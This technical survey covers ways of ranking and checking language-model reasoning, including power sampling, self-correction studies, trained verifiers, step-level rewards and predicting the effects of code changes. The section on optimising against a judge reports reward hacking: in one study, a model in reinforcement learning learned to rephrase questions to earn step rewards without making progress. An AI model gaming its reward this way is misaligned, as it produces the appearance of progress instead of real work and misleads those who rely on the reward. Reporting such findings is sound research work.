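A base model gives every text a probability, so it ranks answers by how likely they are. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) turns this ranking into a method called power sampling. Ordinary sampling produces a text *x* with the model's probability *p*(*x*). Power sampling aims to produce it with a probability proportional to *p*(*x*)^α, where α is greater than 1, so likely texts become more common and unlikely ones rarer.

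Lowering the temperature has a similar effect, but on each token separately. The language of two-letter texts described earlier shows the difference. AA had a weight of 8, BA and BB had 5 each, and AB never occurred. With α = 2, the weights change as follows:

| | Texts starting with A | Texts starting with B | Chance of A first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 8 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 44% |
| Sharpening the first token only | 8² = 64 | 10² = 100 | 39% |
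| Power sampling | 8² = 64 | 5² + 5² = 50 | 56% |

Sharpening the first token adds up the probabilities of all the endings that could follow it and then squares the total, while power sampling squares the probability of each whole text before adding. When the exponent α is 4, the value Karan and Du found best for reasoning, the text starts with A 29% of the time with first-token sharpening and 77% of the time with power sampling.

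*Power-SMC* (2026) and *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) both describe power sampling as low-temperature sampling with an extra factor for the future. The weight of a token *a* is

p(a)^α × Σ p(c)^α, summing over every continuation *c* that could follow *a*.

In the example, the sum is 1 after A, which has only one continuation, and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 after B. Multiplying 64 by 1 and 100 by 0.5 gives the 64 to 50 in the table. A token therefore gains weight when the model is confident about what follows it. As shown earlier, an exact predictor of correct solutions multiplies the probability of a step by the chance of success after it. Power sampling uses the model's confidence in place of that chance, so it helps only to the extent that confident continuations tend to be correct.

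Nobody can calculate the sum for real texts, so Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The program writes a draft, picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything after it. If the rewrite comes from the unmodified model, the program accepts it with probability

min(1, (p(new) / p(old))^(α − 1)).

With α = 2, it always accepts a rewrite of BA as AA and accepts the reverse 5/8 of the time. After enough rewrites, each text appears with probability proportional to *p*^α. For real problems, the program adds 192 tokens at a time and attempts ten rewrites after each addition. It draws the rewrites at a low temperature and adjusts the acceptance rule to account for that. An answer of average length requires generating almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

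This procedure proposes changes to a candidate, evaluates them, and keeps or undoes them, without any information from outside the model. Karan and Du compared it with training the model on a set of maths problems with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning on checked answers. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Method | Competition maths (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
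|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on maths and beat it on programming, which the reinforcement learning had not covered. But on maths, lowering the temperature accounted for 19 of the 25 points that power sampling gained over ordinary sampling. The largest advantage over reinforcement learning that Karan and Du report, 59.8 points on programming, was for Phi-3.5-mini. That model had already been trained to follow instructions, and reinforcement learning had reduced its programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so the comparison is weak evidence for power sampling.

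*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer base models and harder problems, and found a much larger gap between power sampling and reinforcement learning. On MATH500, power sampling raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. Power sampling gained less than in the earlier test partly because the baseline already used a temperature of 0.6. On the 2024 AIME competition, power sampling scored 9.6%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling and 23.1% for reinforcement learning. On the 2025 competition, power sampling did better than ordinary sampling but no better than always picking the most probable token.

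Power sampling also didn't help the model solve new problems. Over eight runs on MATH500, it solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once, and ordinary sampling solved 408. Power sampling's higher average came from solving the same problems more reliably.

Another experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues suggests that the base model can carry out most of a better solution but doesn't rank the better token first at a few important points. They let the base model write each answer, but used the token preferred by the model trained with reinforcement learning wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Part of the gain came from the trained model's usual first word, "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin with that word raised accuracy to 13.2%. When the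 researchers then used the base model's own most probable token at the later points of disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7%.

Power sampling lowers accuracy when the most likely answer is wrong. Suppose a model answers the bat-and-ball puzzle with "ten cents" 60% of the time and "five cents" 40% of the time, and each answer has only one wording. At α = 4, the chance of the correct answer, five cents, falls from 40% to 16%. If the percentages were swapped, it would rise from 60% to 84%.

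Power sampling can favor a wrong answer even when the correct answer is more likely overall. If three correct solutions have a probability of 20% each and one wrong solution has 40%, power sampling with α = 4 reduces accuracy from 60% to 16%, because it weights each solution separately instead of combining the three that give the same answer.

### Asking the model

Asking a model whether an answer is true separates the answer's correctness from the likelihood of its wording. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had models answer a question, then showed them the question and their answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They called the probability of the "true" option P(True). Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly matched how often the answers were correct. According to *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning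 Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), these judgements improved significantly when the prompt contained up to 20 examples, so the models had some information about correctness that P(True) didn't reflect without examples. Answers written by smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge.

A solver also has to act on the judgement. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models solve a problem, review their solution, and answer again using the review. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy fell for all four models.

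| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Earlier studies had reported improvements because they used the known answer to decide when to stop revising, so the model could not change a correct answer. With that help, GPT-3.5 reached 84.3%. Without it, GPT-3.5 was more likely to change a correct answer to a wrong one than to correct a wrong one.

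Such mistakes matter more when a model is already accurate. GPT-4 answered 95.5% of the questions correctly, so a review that spoils 1% of its correct answers must fix 21% of its wrong ones to break even. Majority voting was also more accurate than discussion for the same number of responses. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised each other's answers over two rounds reached 83.0% with nine responses, while a majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

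Those models are now old, and newer ones correct themselves more often. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, had each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, used another model to insert an error, and let the first model continue as if it had written the error itself. In one problem, Eliza earns 1.2 times her usual rate for overtime, and the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B continued with the wrong rate for a sentence, then noted that the problem said 1.2 and recalculated. These are the results on GSM8K:

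| Model | Correct without the error | Correct after the error |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96.4% | 89.3% |

Most of the smaller models rarely recovered, while DeepSeek-R1 almost always did. QwQ's recovery rate fell to 24.0% when the altered beginning came from another model, so its recovery depended on the style of the text. None of these models was a base model.

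A correct final answer also does not prove that a model noticed the error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates three outcomes: the model corrects the error, ignores it and still reaches the right answer, or carries it through to a wrong answer. Models corrected the error in 27% of the altered solutions. A test that checks only final answers would count the ignored errors as recoveries too.

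Planted errors may be easier to catch than a model's own. A planted error often contradicts the question, as the overtime rate did, while a model's own error is usually something it predicted as likely. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to correct planted errors, but performance improved little, even on simple tasks. The trained models sometimes caught their own mistake and then repeated it. Ye and colleagues had success with inserted errors, perhaps because their models were trained from scratch and saw such errors throughout. They also found correction hard to add to a model afterwards.

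*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and concludes that they fail mainly because they do not detect errors as they write. Inserting expressions of uncertainty into the text tended to turn the models away from wrong paths. But even with the error pointed out, they solved fewer than 40% of the problems, so detecting errors cannot be the only difficulty.

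### Judging whether a puzzle can still be solved

A solver often has to judge a partial solution that contains no visible error but may be a dead end. In *FINEREASON*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this with four kinds of puzzle, using 500 positions from each. One was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. From 3, 8, 5 and 5, for example, a player might subtract the fives or add them:

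| First operation | Numbers left | Can the player still reach 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 − 5 = 0 | 3, 8, 0 | yes, 3 × 8 + 0 |
| 5 + 5 = 10 | 3, 8, 10 | no |

The second position looks promising because 3 × 8 is 24, but the rules also require using the 10. A correct "yes" means that a perfect solver's chance of success from that position is 1, and a correct "no" means it is 0.

The models could write out their reasoning but could not use programs. Random guessing would be right half the time. On Sudoku, GPT-4o was right 52.4% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 51.6%, while the reasoning models Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and OpenAI's o1 reached 69.2% and 81.0%. GPT-4o called almost every position solvable and recognised only 6.4% of the dead ends, so a solver relying on it would almost never backtrack. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking recognised 87.2% of the dead ends, but more than a third of the positions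 it rejected were solvable.

Models often failed to make a good move even when they were given the correct verdict. In another part of the test, Chen and colleagues told the models whether each position was solvable and asked for the next move. GPT-4o made a valid move in only 23.0% of Game of 24 positions, and o1 did so in 86.6%. On Sudoku, most models did much better when they had to continue from the current position than when they had to return to an earlier one.

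### Training a judge on final answers

Training on marked solutions gives a judge information that ordinary text seldom states. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K and used it to train verifiers from versions of GPT-3:

1. They trained one model, the generator, on about 7,500 problems with written solutions.
2. The generator wrote 100 new solutions to each of those problems, about 750,000 in all.
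3. A program marked each solution correct if its final answer matched the known one.
4. They trained a second model, the verifier, to predict these marks.

To solve a new problem, the generator writes 100 solutions and the program returns the one the verifier scores highest. This improved accuracy about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. It didn't help when there were few training problems, probably because the verifier learned the answers to those problems instead of how to recognise sound reasoning.

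No person has to read the solutions to produce the marks, but the marks can be wrong about the reasoning. A solution with two errors that cancel out still counts as correct, so the verifier learns to rate such solutions as correct.

Cobbe and colleagues had the verifier make a prediction after every token, not only at the end. Since the mark records whether the whole solution succeeded, the best prediction partway through is the generator's chance of success from that point. The verifier therefore learns to estimate *V* for partial solutions, although nobody labels them. Predictions partway through are harder to learn, but the verifier trained on them eventually judged complete solutions better than one trained to predict only at the end.

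Verifiers also improved when Cobbe and colleagues kept training them to predict the text of solutions. This suggests that predicting solutions and judging them draw on some of the same knowledge.

### Labels and rewards for single steps

A mark for the whole solution does not show which step was wrong, so researchers also label single steps, commonly in one of two ways. Setlur and colleagues describe earlier work in which people marked steps as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, which is too expensive to do on a large scale. Other researchers had a program label each step with the estimated chance of success after it. Using these automatic labels as rewards in reinforcement learning had improved results by only 1–2% over judging whole solutions.

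Setlur and colleagues argue that these labels measure the wrong quantity because, as their earlier example showed, a high chance of success after a step does not mean that the step helped. Their own reward for a step adds two numbers:

the chance of success after the step + α × the change the step makes to the prover's chance of success.

The first number is for the model in training. The prover is a separate model that continues the solution, and α here is the weight given to the prover's progress.

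The choice of prover matters because a step must make a visible difference to its chance of success. One convenient prover is the original model with several attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *q* and an answer key picks out any success, then *K* attempts succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^K. Suppose a step raises *q* from 0.2 to 0.3:

| Attempts | Chance before the step | Chance after the step | Change |
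|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.590 | 0.760 | 0.170 |
| 32 | 0.999 | 1.000 | less than 0.001 |

The step's effect is easier to see with four attempts than with 32, which hide it. Setlur and colleagues also found that four attempts worked best when they used the prover to guide a search. When they compared provers of different sizes, the best one for a 27-billion-parameter model was a weaker 9-billion-parameter model.

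A verifier trained to predict the prover's progress made it unnecessary to run the prover during the search. The training labels were the prover's estimated chances of success at many points in its own solutions. Labeling many different steps roughly worked better with a small budget, while labeling each step more accurately worked better with a large one.

A search that used this verifier to choose between partial solutions was over 8% more accurate than ranking complete solutions with an ordinary verifier. Using it as a reward in reinforcement learning gave over 6% higher accuracy than rewarding only the outcome, and reached the same accuracy with a fifth to a sixth of the training. It also helped the model solve problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. The reward credits a helpful step even when the whole solution fails, so the model can learn from attempts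 that would get no reward for their outcome.

### Verdicts as next tokens

Cobbe's verifiers output a number through an extra part added to the network, and they were trained on the marks with a different objective from next-token prediction. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, showed that neither is necessary. They used ordinary next-token prediction to train a model on text containing a problem, a solution, the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and the right verdict. The model's score for a new solution is the probability it gives to "Yes" after the same question.

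This training can teach a model exactly what a classifier learns. A classifier that gives a solution a probability *r* of being correct has a loss of −log *r* if the solution is correct and −log(1 − *r*) if it isn't. In the same two cases, a next-token model has a loss of −log p(Yes) and −log p(No). If the model gives no probability to any other token, p(No) equals 1 − p(Yes), so the two losses are the same. In the experiments, the simple next-token verifier did as well as the classifier or slightly better.

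Unlike a classifier, a next-token verifier can also write out a check before giving its verdict. In one problem, a man buys two services that cost $10 each, less 20% for buying them together. One solution took $10 as the price of both, so it counted $8 for the pair instead of $16. A classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The next-token verifier worked out the cost of the pair, found the mistake, and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015 over 32 written checks.

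Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model than Gemini 1.0 Pro, to write out checks of solutions. Gemini wrote the training examples by comparing each solution with one that had reached the right answer, and the researchers kept only the checks that ended in the right verdict. When Gemma chose among Gemini's solutions to GSM8K problems, accuracy rose from 73% to 93.4%. Gemma chose better than Gemini did when asked to judge, even though Gemini was more capable and also wrote out its checks.

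The trained verifier could also judge solutions to harder problems than those it had learned from. After training only on school maths, it raised accuracy on competition problems from 28% to 44.6%. On other maths tests, its advantage over a classifier was smaller, ranging from 0.5 points on elementary maths to 3.5 points on abstract algebra. Training one model to both write and judge solutions generally made it better at both, although too many solutions in the training data made it worse at judging.

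These results weaken the argument that next-token prediction is the wrong objective for learning to evaluate. With the same objective, the judge improved when its training text contained reliable verdicts, so the problem may be that ordinary text lacks labels. But the labels came from comparing final answers with known ones, which is impossible for an unsolved problem. The written checks also came from a model with training beyond prediction, so the experiment doesn't show that a base model could have produced them.

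*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) extends generative verifiers to subjects where a program cannot easily compare two answers, and uses their confidence as a reward in reinforcement learning. These verifiers receive a reference answer along with the candidate, so they can recognise a correct answer in different words without having to work out the answer themselves.

### When judging is easier than solving

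A judge is useful if recognising a good solution takes less ability than producing one. Whether it does depends on the problem. Checking the factors of a number, such as 8,633 in the earlier example, is easier than finding them. But the most direct way to check an answer to 89 × 97 is to do the multiplication again, so judging that answer is about as hard as producing it.

Judging can be the harder task when a solution is only partial. One successful continuation proves that a position is solvable, but proving that it is a dead end may require ruling out every continuation. With three numbers left in the Game of 24, there are at most 108 ways to continue, which is few enough to write out, but a Sudoku grid with many empty cells has far too many to list.

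*FINEREASON* has some measurements of the gap, because Chen and colleagues also had the models solve whole puzzles. In graph colouring, the player has to give connected points different colours using a limited number of colours.

| Model | Game of 24: solved | Game of 24: positions judged correctly | Graph colouring: solved | Graph colouring: positions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 82.6% | 7.8% | 56.4% |
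| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7% | 93.4% | 35.3% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 48.0% | 96.0% | 80.4% | 92.6% |
| o1 | 54.1% | 97.4% | 78.4% | 94.6% |

The columns are not directly comparable, since guessing would score 50% on judging and almost 0% on solving. GPT-4o was still much better at judging than at solving in the Game of 24. In graph colouring, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved over a third of the puzzles but judged positions only a little better than chance. The gap on one kind of problem is therefore a poor guide to the gap on another, even for the same model.

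A language model may judge written maths solutions well without following the reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suggest that the verifier often used rough signs of quality instead of checking thoroughly. Such signs can distinguish a careless solution from a careful one, but they are less useful when all the candidates look careful. Kadavath and colleagues found that smaller models' answers are easier to judge, which fits this explanation, though those answers may also have contained more obvious mistakes.

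Someone choosing a judge for a particular model can measure the gap by having the model write many solutions to problems with known answers. They can then compare three scores: the accuracy of a single solution, the accuracy of the solution the judge picks, and the share of problems with at least one correct solution. The last score is the highest any judge could reach by choosing among those solutions. They should also compare the judge with a majority vote, which doesn't require a judge.

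### When a solver optimises against its judge

A judge can be accurate on ordinary solutions and still fail when a solver searches for whatever gets the highest score. In the experiments by Cobbe and colleagues, accuracy rose as the verifier chose among more solutions, up to about 400, and then fell. They suggest that a larger search is more likely to turn up a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

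A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose 5% of solutions are correct, one in 1,000 is wrong but scores higher than any correct one, and the rest score lower than the correct ones. The judge then picks a correct solution only if the candidates include at least one and none of the high-scoring wrong ones. For *N* candidates, the probability of this is 0.999^N − 0.949^N.

| Candidates | Chance of picking a correct solution |
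|---|---|
| 20 | 63% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 400 | 67% |
| 2,000 | 14% |

If a judge makes a serious mistake on one solution in 1,000, a search through 2,000 solutions will usually find at least one such mistake. Cobbe and colleagues got better results by taking a majority vote among the answers of the highest-ranked solutions than by using only the top-ranked one. Voting helps as long as the misleading solutions are few or give different wrong answers.

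Using likelihood to judge answers has similar weaknesses. In the AIME tests by Zhang, Lu and colleagues, power sampling increased the share of answers that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. Repeated text is easy to predict, so rewriting an answer to make it more likely can favor repetition over progress. Karan and Du acknowledge that the most likely text is not necessarily the best reasoning, so they use a moderate value of α.

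Reinforcement learning needs a more reliable judge than choosing among samples does, because it trains the generator to produce whatever scores well. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step with a strong prover's chance of success, the model learned to just rephrase the question. The prover could still solve the problem after each rephrasing, so rephrasing earned a high reward. Rewarding the *change* in the prover's chance of success removes this loophole, because rephrasing doesn't change that chance. With that reward, training continued to improve the model even after it had become stronger than the prover. But the reward in those runs also depended on whether the final answer was correct, which a program could check only because the answers were already known.

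## Predicting the effect of a code change without running it

Code is the easiest place to test whether a model can judge a change, because running both versions shows whether the model was right. Reliable predictions would also save the work of running the code, which for a large project can mean installing many other programs and setting up a secure environment.

### What a model has to track

This Python function returns the length of the longest unbroken run of positive numbers in a list.

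```python
def longest_run(xs):
    best = 0
    run = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > 0:
            run = run + 1
        else:
            run = 0
        best = max(best, run)
    return best
```

Suppose a program changes `x > 0` to `x >= 0`. Programmers call a small automatic change like this a mutation. For the list 2, 5, 0, 3, the two versions proceed as follows:

| Number reached | Original: `run`, `best` | Mutated: `run`, `best` |
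|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| 0 | 0, 2 | 3, 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |

To judge this change without running it, a model has to work out four things:

- the state before the change takes effect (when the loop reaches 0, `run` and `best` are both 2);
- which lines run (the mutated version adds 1 to `run` instead of resetting it);
- how the altered value spreads (`run` goes on to 4 and `best` follows it, so the function returns 4 instead of 2);
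- what the tests require (4 is the better answer only if zeros are supposed to count).

The effect also depends on the input. The list 2, 5, −1, 3 has no zero, so both versions return the same result, 2. With 0, −1, 4, 6, the mutated version takes a different branch at the first number and sets `run` to 1 instead of 0. It still returns 2, because −1 resets `run` and the later run of two numbers is longer. A model that predicted a different result based only on the different branch would be wrong.

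A computer can record the values of a program's variables after each line runs, producing an execution trace. On the list 2, 5, 0, 3, the original function executes 20 lines. As with the shuffled cups described earlier, writing out every intermediate state turns one hard prediction into many easy ones. Meta trained its Code World Model (2025) on execution traces. Length is an obstacle, as it was for written-out searches, because a list of 1,000 numbers would produce a trace of about 4,000 lines.

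### Learning from mutated programs

Mutating code is an easy way to produce many changes with known effects. In *Neural Change Prediction* (2026), Plein, Zidane and colleagues used such mutations to teach a language model what code changes do. They started with QuixBugs, a collection of 40 short Python programs, and mutated 44 functions averaging 13 lines. Their tool altered operators, conditions, assignments and function calls. They then ran the original and mutated versions on test inputs and recorded the outputs.

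They used these records to fine-tune GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, on three tasks. The model had to predict the new output after a change, find the line to change to get a desired output, or write the changed function. Each training example was text that ended with the right answer, so the model learned about the effects of changes by predicting text.

The main dataset had 2,065 examples of single mutations that ran without crashing, in programs with simple inputs such as numbers and lists. The researchers used 80% of the examples for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

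| Task | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, one attempt | Fine-tuned, up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the new output | 33.3% | 84.3% | 87.1% |
| Find the line to change | 9.6% | 66.0% | 82.6% |
| Write a function that behaves as intended on all test inputs | 12.8% | 46.1% | 68.5% |
| Write exactly the intended function | 0.0% | 26.0% | 51.1% |

The last column counts a success if any of the five attempts matched the known answer. For predicting effects, 84.3% is the more relevant figure, because running the program to choose among five predicted outputs would make the prediction unnecessary. Counting any match can make sense for writing code, because a programmer can run each suggestion.

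Plein and colleagues also report 95.0% accuracy on a larger dataset that included mutations that made the program crash or time out. Crashes are often easier to predict than exact outputs. For example, adding a number to a piece of text in Python causes the same error whatever the number is. Of about 524 test examples, 332 were crashes or timeouts, and the model got 99% of them right. Its accuracy on the rest therefore works out at about 88%, almost the same as before, so the higher overall figure comes from the easier mix of examples.

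A bigger question is whether the model learned to trace code or learned about these particular programs. The 2,065 examples came from only 430 mutated functions, or about five inputs per function. The researchers do not report holding any program out of the training data, or keeping all the examples from one mutated function together. If they split the examples at random, and a test example had four others from the same mutated function, there was a 99.8% chance that at least one of those four was in the training set. The model could then have already learned what the same change did with a different input.

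When Plein and colleagues combined all the inputs for each mutated function into a single example, the share of functions that the model rewrote correctly fell from 68.5% to 41.9%. Combining the inputs prevents the same mutated function from appearing in both training and testing, but it also reduced the dataset to 430 examples. The model also had three attempts instead of five. Plein and colleagues attribute the fall to the smaller dataset, but they didn't test the effect of dataset size separately from the effect of removing the overlap.

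Overlap is less of a problem when a model is trained on mutations of one project and then used on that same project, which is the intended use. A fair test of how well the model handles unfamiliar programs would keep whole programs out of the training data.

The comparison with the original model also makes the task look harder for language models in general than it is. GPT-4.1-mini was over a year old when the study appeared, and it is not a reasoning model. A reasoning model could write out a trace of a 13-line function before answering, but the study did not test one on these programs. Fine-tuning may also have taught the model the expected form of an answer, which would especially help it find line numbers.

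With two or three mutations at once, accuracy at predicting outputs rose to 96.8%, but the training data came from a set of 74,158 examples, about 36 times as large as the original. The model did much worse when it had to work backwards from the desired output. It identified all the lines to change in 33.6% of cases and wrote a function with the right behaviour in 49.2%.

The same researchers trained models to change the styling of web pages. Fine-tuning raised the share of requested changes that GPT-4.1-mini made correctly from 32.0% to 95.5%, and the share reached 100% when they trained and tested it on a single page template. But a request such as "change color from red to blue" already states the change, so the model only has to find where to make it. Swapping two elements requires working out new positions and sizes, and the model got the height exactly right only 5.6% of the time and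 within 20 pixels 46.3% of the time.

### Comparing two patches in a large project

In a real project, the information needed to predict a change's effect may be in code several files away from the change. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) tested models on this by giving them two patches, or sets of code edits, for the same bug. The models had to decide whether the two patches would pass and fail exactly the same tests.

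One pair of patches was meant to fix a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites, that printed two-digit years incorrectly for dates before the year 1000. One patch formatted the year as four digits and kept the last two. The other took the remainder after dividing the year by 100. For the year 476, both seem to give 76, and a model given a plain prompt classified them as equivalent. But the first patch crashes because it calls `format` with a number, and the file it edits defines its own `format` function that takes a date.

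The model found this definition when the prompt required it to fill in a template before giving its verdict. It had to state what each patch changes, what each test does under each patch, and which test, if any, shows a difference. Ugare and Chandra call this semi-formal reasoning. The model could read the whole project and run small scripts to check how Python behaves, but it could not run the project's own code.

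They first tried the template on 170 pairs chosen to be difficult. It raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 78.2% to 88.8%, and the model took 2.8 times as many steps. The percentages they report correspond to these numbers of mistakes:

| | Pairs | Mistakes with a plain prompt | Mistakes with the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that behave alike | 100 | 22 | 7 |
| Patches that behave differently | 70 | 15 | 12 |

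Most of the improvement came from the model reporting fewer differences where none existed. The template helped much less with finding real differences, and the model still missed 17% of them.

The second test used 200 patches written by a coding agent, a language model that works on a project by issuing commands and reading the results. Half of the patches were correct. The model compared each one with the developers' own patch and could read the tests.

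| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One response, given only the bug report and the patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| One response, also given the full text of the edited files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Exploring the project, plain prompt | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Exploring the project, with the template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

Letting Opus explore the project helped it with only two more patches out of 200, while adding the template helped with another 12. So access to the right file isn't enough if the model doesn't follow the code in it. A simple measure of how similar the text of the two patches is was right 73% of the time, though Ugare and Chandra chose its cut-off using the same 200 patches.

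They found three main causes of the mistakes Opus still made with the template. Sometimes it assumed what a function did without tracing it fully. When the source of an outside library was unavailable, it guessed from the function's name. In other cases, it found a real difference between the patches but wrongly decided that the difference would not affect any test. Avoiding that last mistake, as with the list 0, −1, 4, 6, requires following an altered value to the end to find out whether it matters.

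The template did not help with every task. In a test on 90 Java bugs, Opus found all the faulty lines for four more bugs when it used the template, while Sonnet did so for one fewer. Longer tracing can also make a wrong answer look well supported. When asked about a Python project, the model carefully traced five functions but reported a problem that later code already handled.

The model in these results had the developers' correct patch to compare with. Ugare and Chandra suggest using the method to reward a model during reinforcement learning, where known solutions are available. Someone repairing a new bug has no such patch and would have to predict from the tests and the code alone whether the tests pass.

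### Predicting which lines run

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, separately tested one part of predicting a code change's effect. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the faulty functions from 832 Java bugs, along with the failing tests. Each model predicted which lines the tests would execute, wrote a repair, and then predicted this again for the repaired version.

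The researchers scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted lines that ran with the share of executed lines that the model predicted. In this table, a repair counts as passing if it passed all the developers' tests, and as failing if it ran but did not pass them all.

| Model | Faulty code, repair passed | Faulty code, repair failed | Repaired code, repair passed | Repaired code, repair failed |
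|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.751 | 0.714 | 0.779 | 0.697 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.866 | 0.767 | 0.922 | 0.757 |
| GPT-5 | 0.872 | 0.753 | 0.707 | 0.482 |

All three models predicted execution better for the bugs they repaired successfully. GPT-5 was the best at predicting how the original code would execute but much worse at predicting how its own repaired version would.

F1 can be high even when the model gets the important line wrong. On the list 2, 5, 0, 3, the mutated `longest_run` never reaches the line that resets `run`. A model that predicted that every line runs would be wrong about the only thing the mutation changed, but its F1 would still be 0.93. The reset line is in a branch, and 39 of the 44 low-scoring predictions that Cai and colleagues examined by hand also involved a branch.

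A short, simple function makes both predicting lines and repairing bugs easier, so the link between them doesn't prove that one helps the other. The models passed all the tests for 37.0% to 55.9% of bugs when they predicted the lines first, compared with 21.0% to 26.3% when they only had to write a repair. But in the second case they hadn't received the failing tests, so the difference may not come from the prediction.

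In a fairer comparison from the same study, the models received the same functions and failing tests, but they wrote the repair first and then some new tests.

| Model | Predicted the lines before repairing | Repaired first, then wrote tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.0% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.4% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 46.5% |

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 repaired considerably more bugs when they traced the code's execution first. This is better evidence that tracing helps with repair, although the two prompts also differed in their other instructions.

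### When checking is worth the cost

A coding agent makes dozens of choices while fixing a bug, such as which file to read, what to edit and when to submit. Predicting the effect of every possible choice takes a lot of computation. In *SWE-Verifier*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to identify which choices need checking.

The small model scores each command the agent proposes. If the score is high, the agent carries out the command. If it is low, the agent proposes alternatives, and the small model scores those too and picks the best. The general methods for training a judge appear in the previous section. Here, the training data included the real results of the commands:

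1. The researchers collected 500 successful repairs by stronger agents.
2. At each step of those repairs, they had several models propose different commands.
3. They ran each command from the same point and recorded what happened.
4. GPT-5.6 read the commands and their results, described the likely outcome and usefulness of each command, and gave it a score.
5. The small model, with 4 billion parameters, learned to produce these descriptions and scores before a command runs.

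They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and other requests from Python projects. These are the results for an agent using the model MiniMax-M2.7, with the cost of running it without any checks set to 1:

| Method | Steps checked | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 75.47% | 1.00 |
| Trained small model, selected steps | 3.43% | 77.20% | 1.09 |
| Untrained small model, selected steps | 12.61% | 76.93% | 1.20 |
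| Untrained small model, every step | 100% | 76.40% | 2.26 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 checking itself, every step | 100% | 75.27% | 3.35 |

With the best method, the agent solved about nine more tasks out of 500 than it did without checks. That gain of about 1.8 points is small given the reported spread, which was 1.40 points without checks and 0.87 with them. The result is somewhat more convincing because the same small model raised the score of a second agent, which used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 72.60% to 74.27%. The researchers had chosen the threshold for MiniMax-M2.7 using 202 of the same tasks but did not adjust it for DeepSeek. They also counted the small model as free to run.

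Training the small model mostly made it check fewer steps. The untrained version solved almost as many tasks but checked nearly four times as many steps.

Checking more steps can make an agent solve fewer tasks. On the 202 tasks, the agent solved 68.48% with no checks, 72.28% when one trained version of the small model checked 0.47% of steps, and 67.16% when it checked all of them. Zou and colleagues suggest that the alternatives an agent proposes are often too similar for the small model to rank well. The small model had trained on clearly different commands from weak and strong models. An unnecessary check can also replace a good choice with a worse one, as with the self-reviews described earlier.

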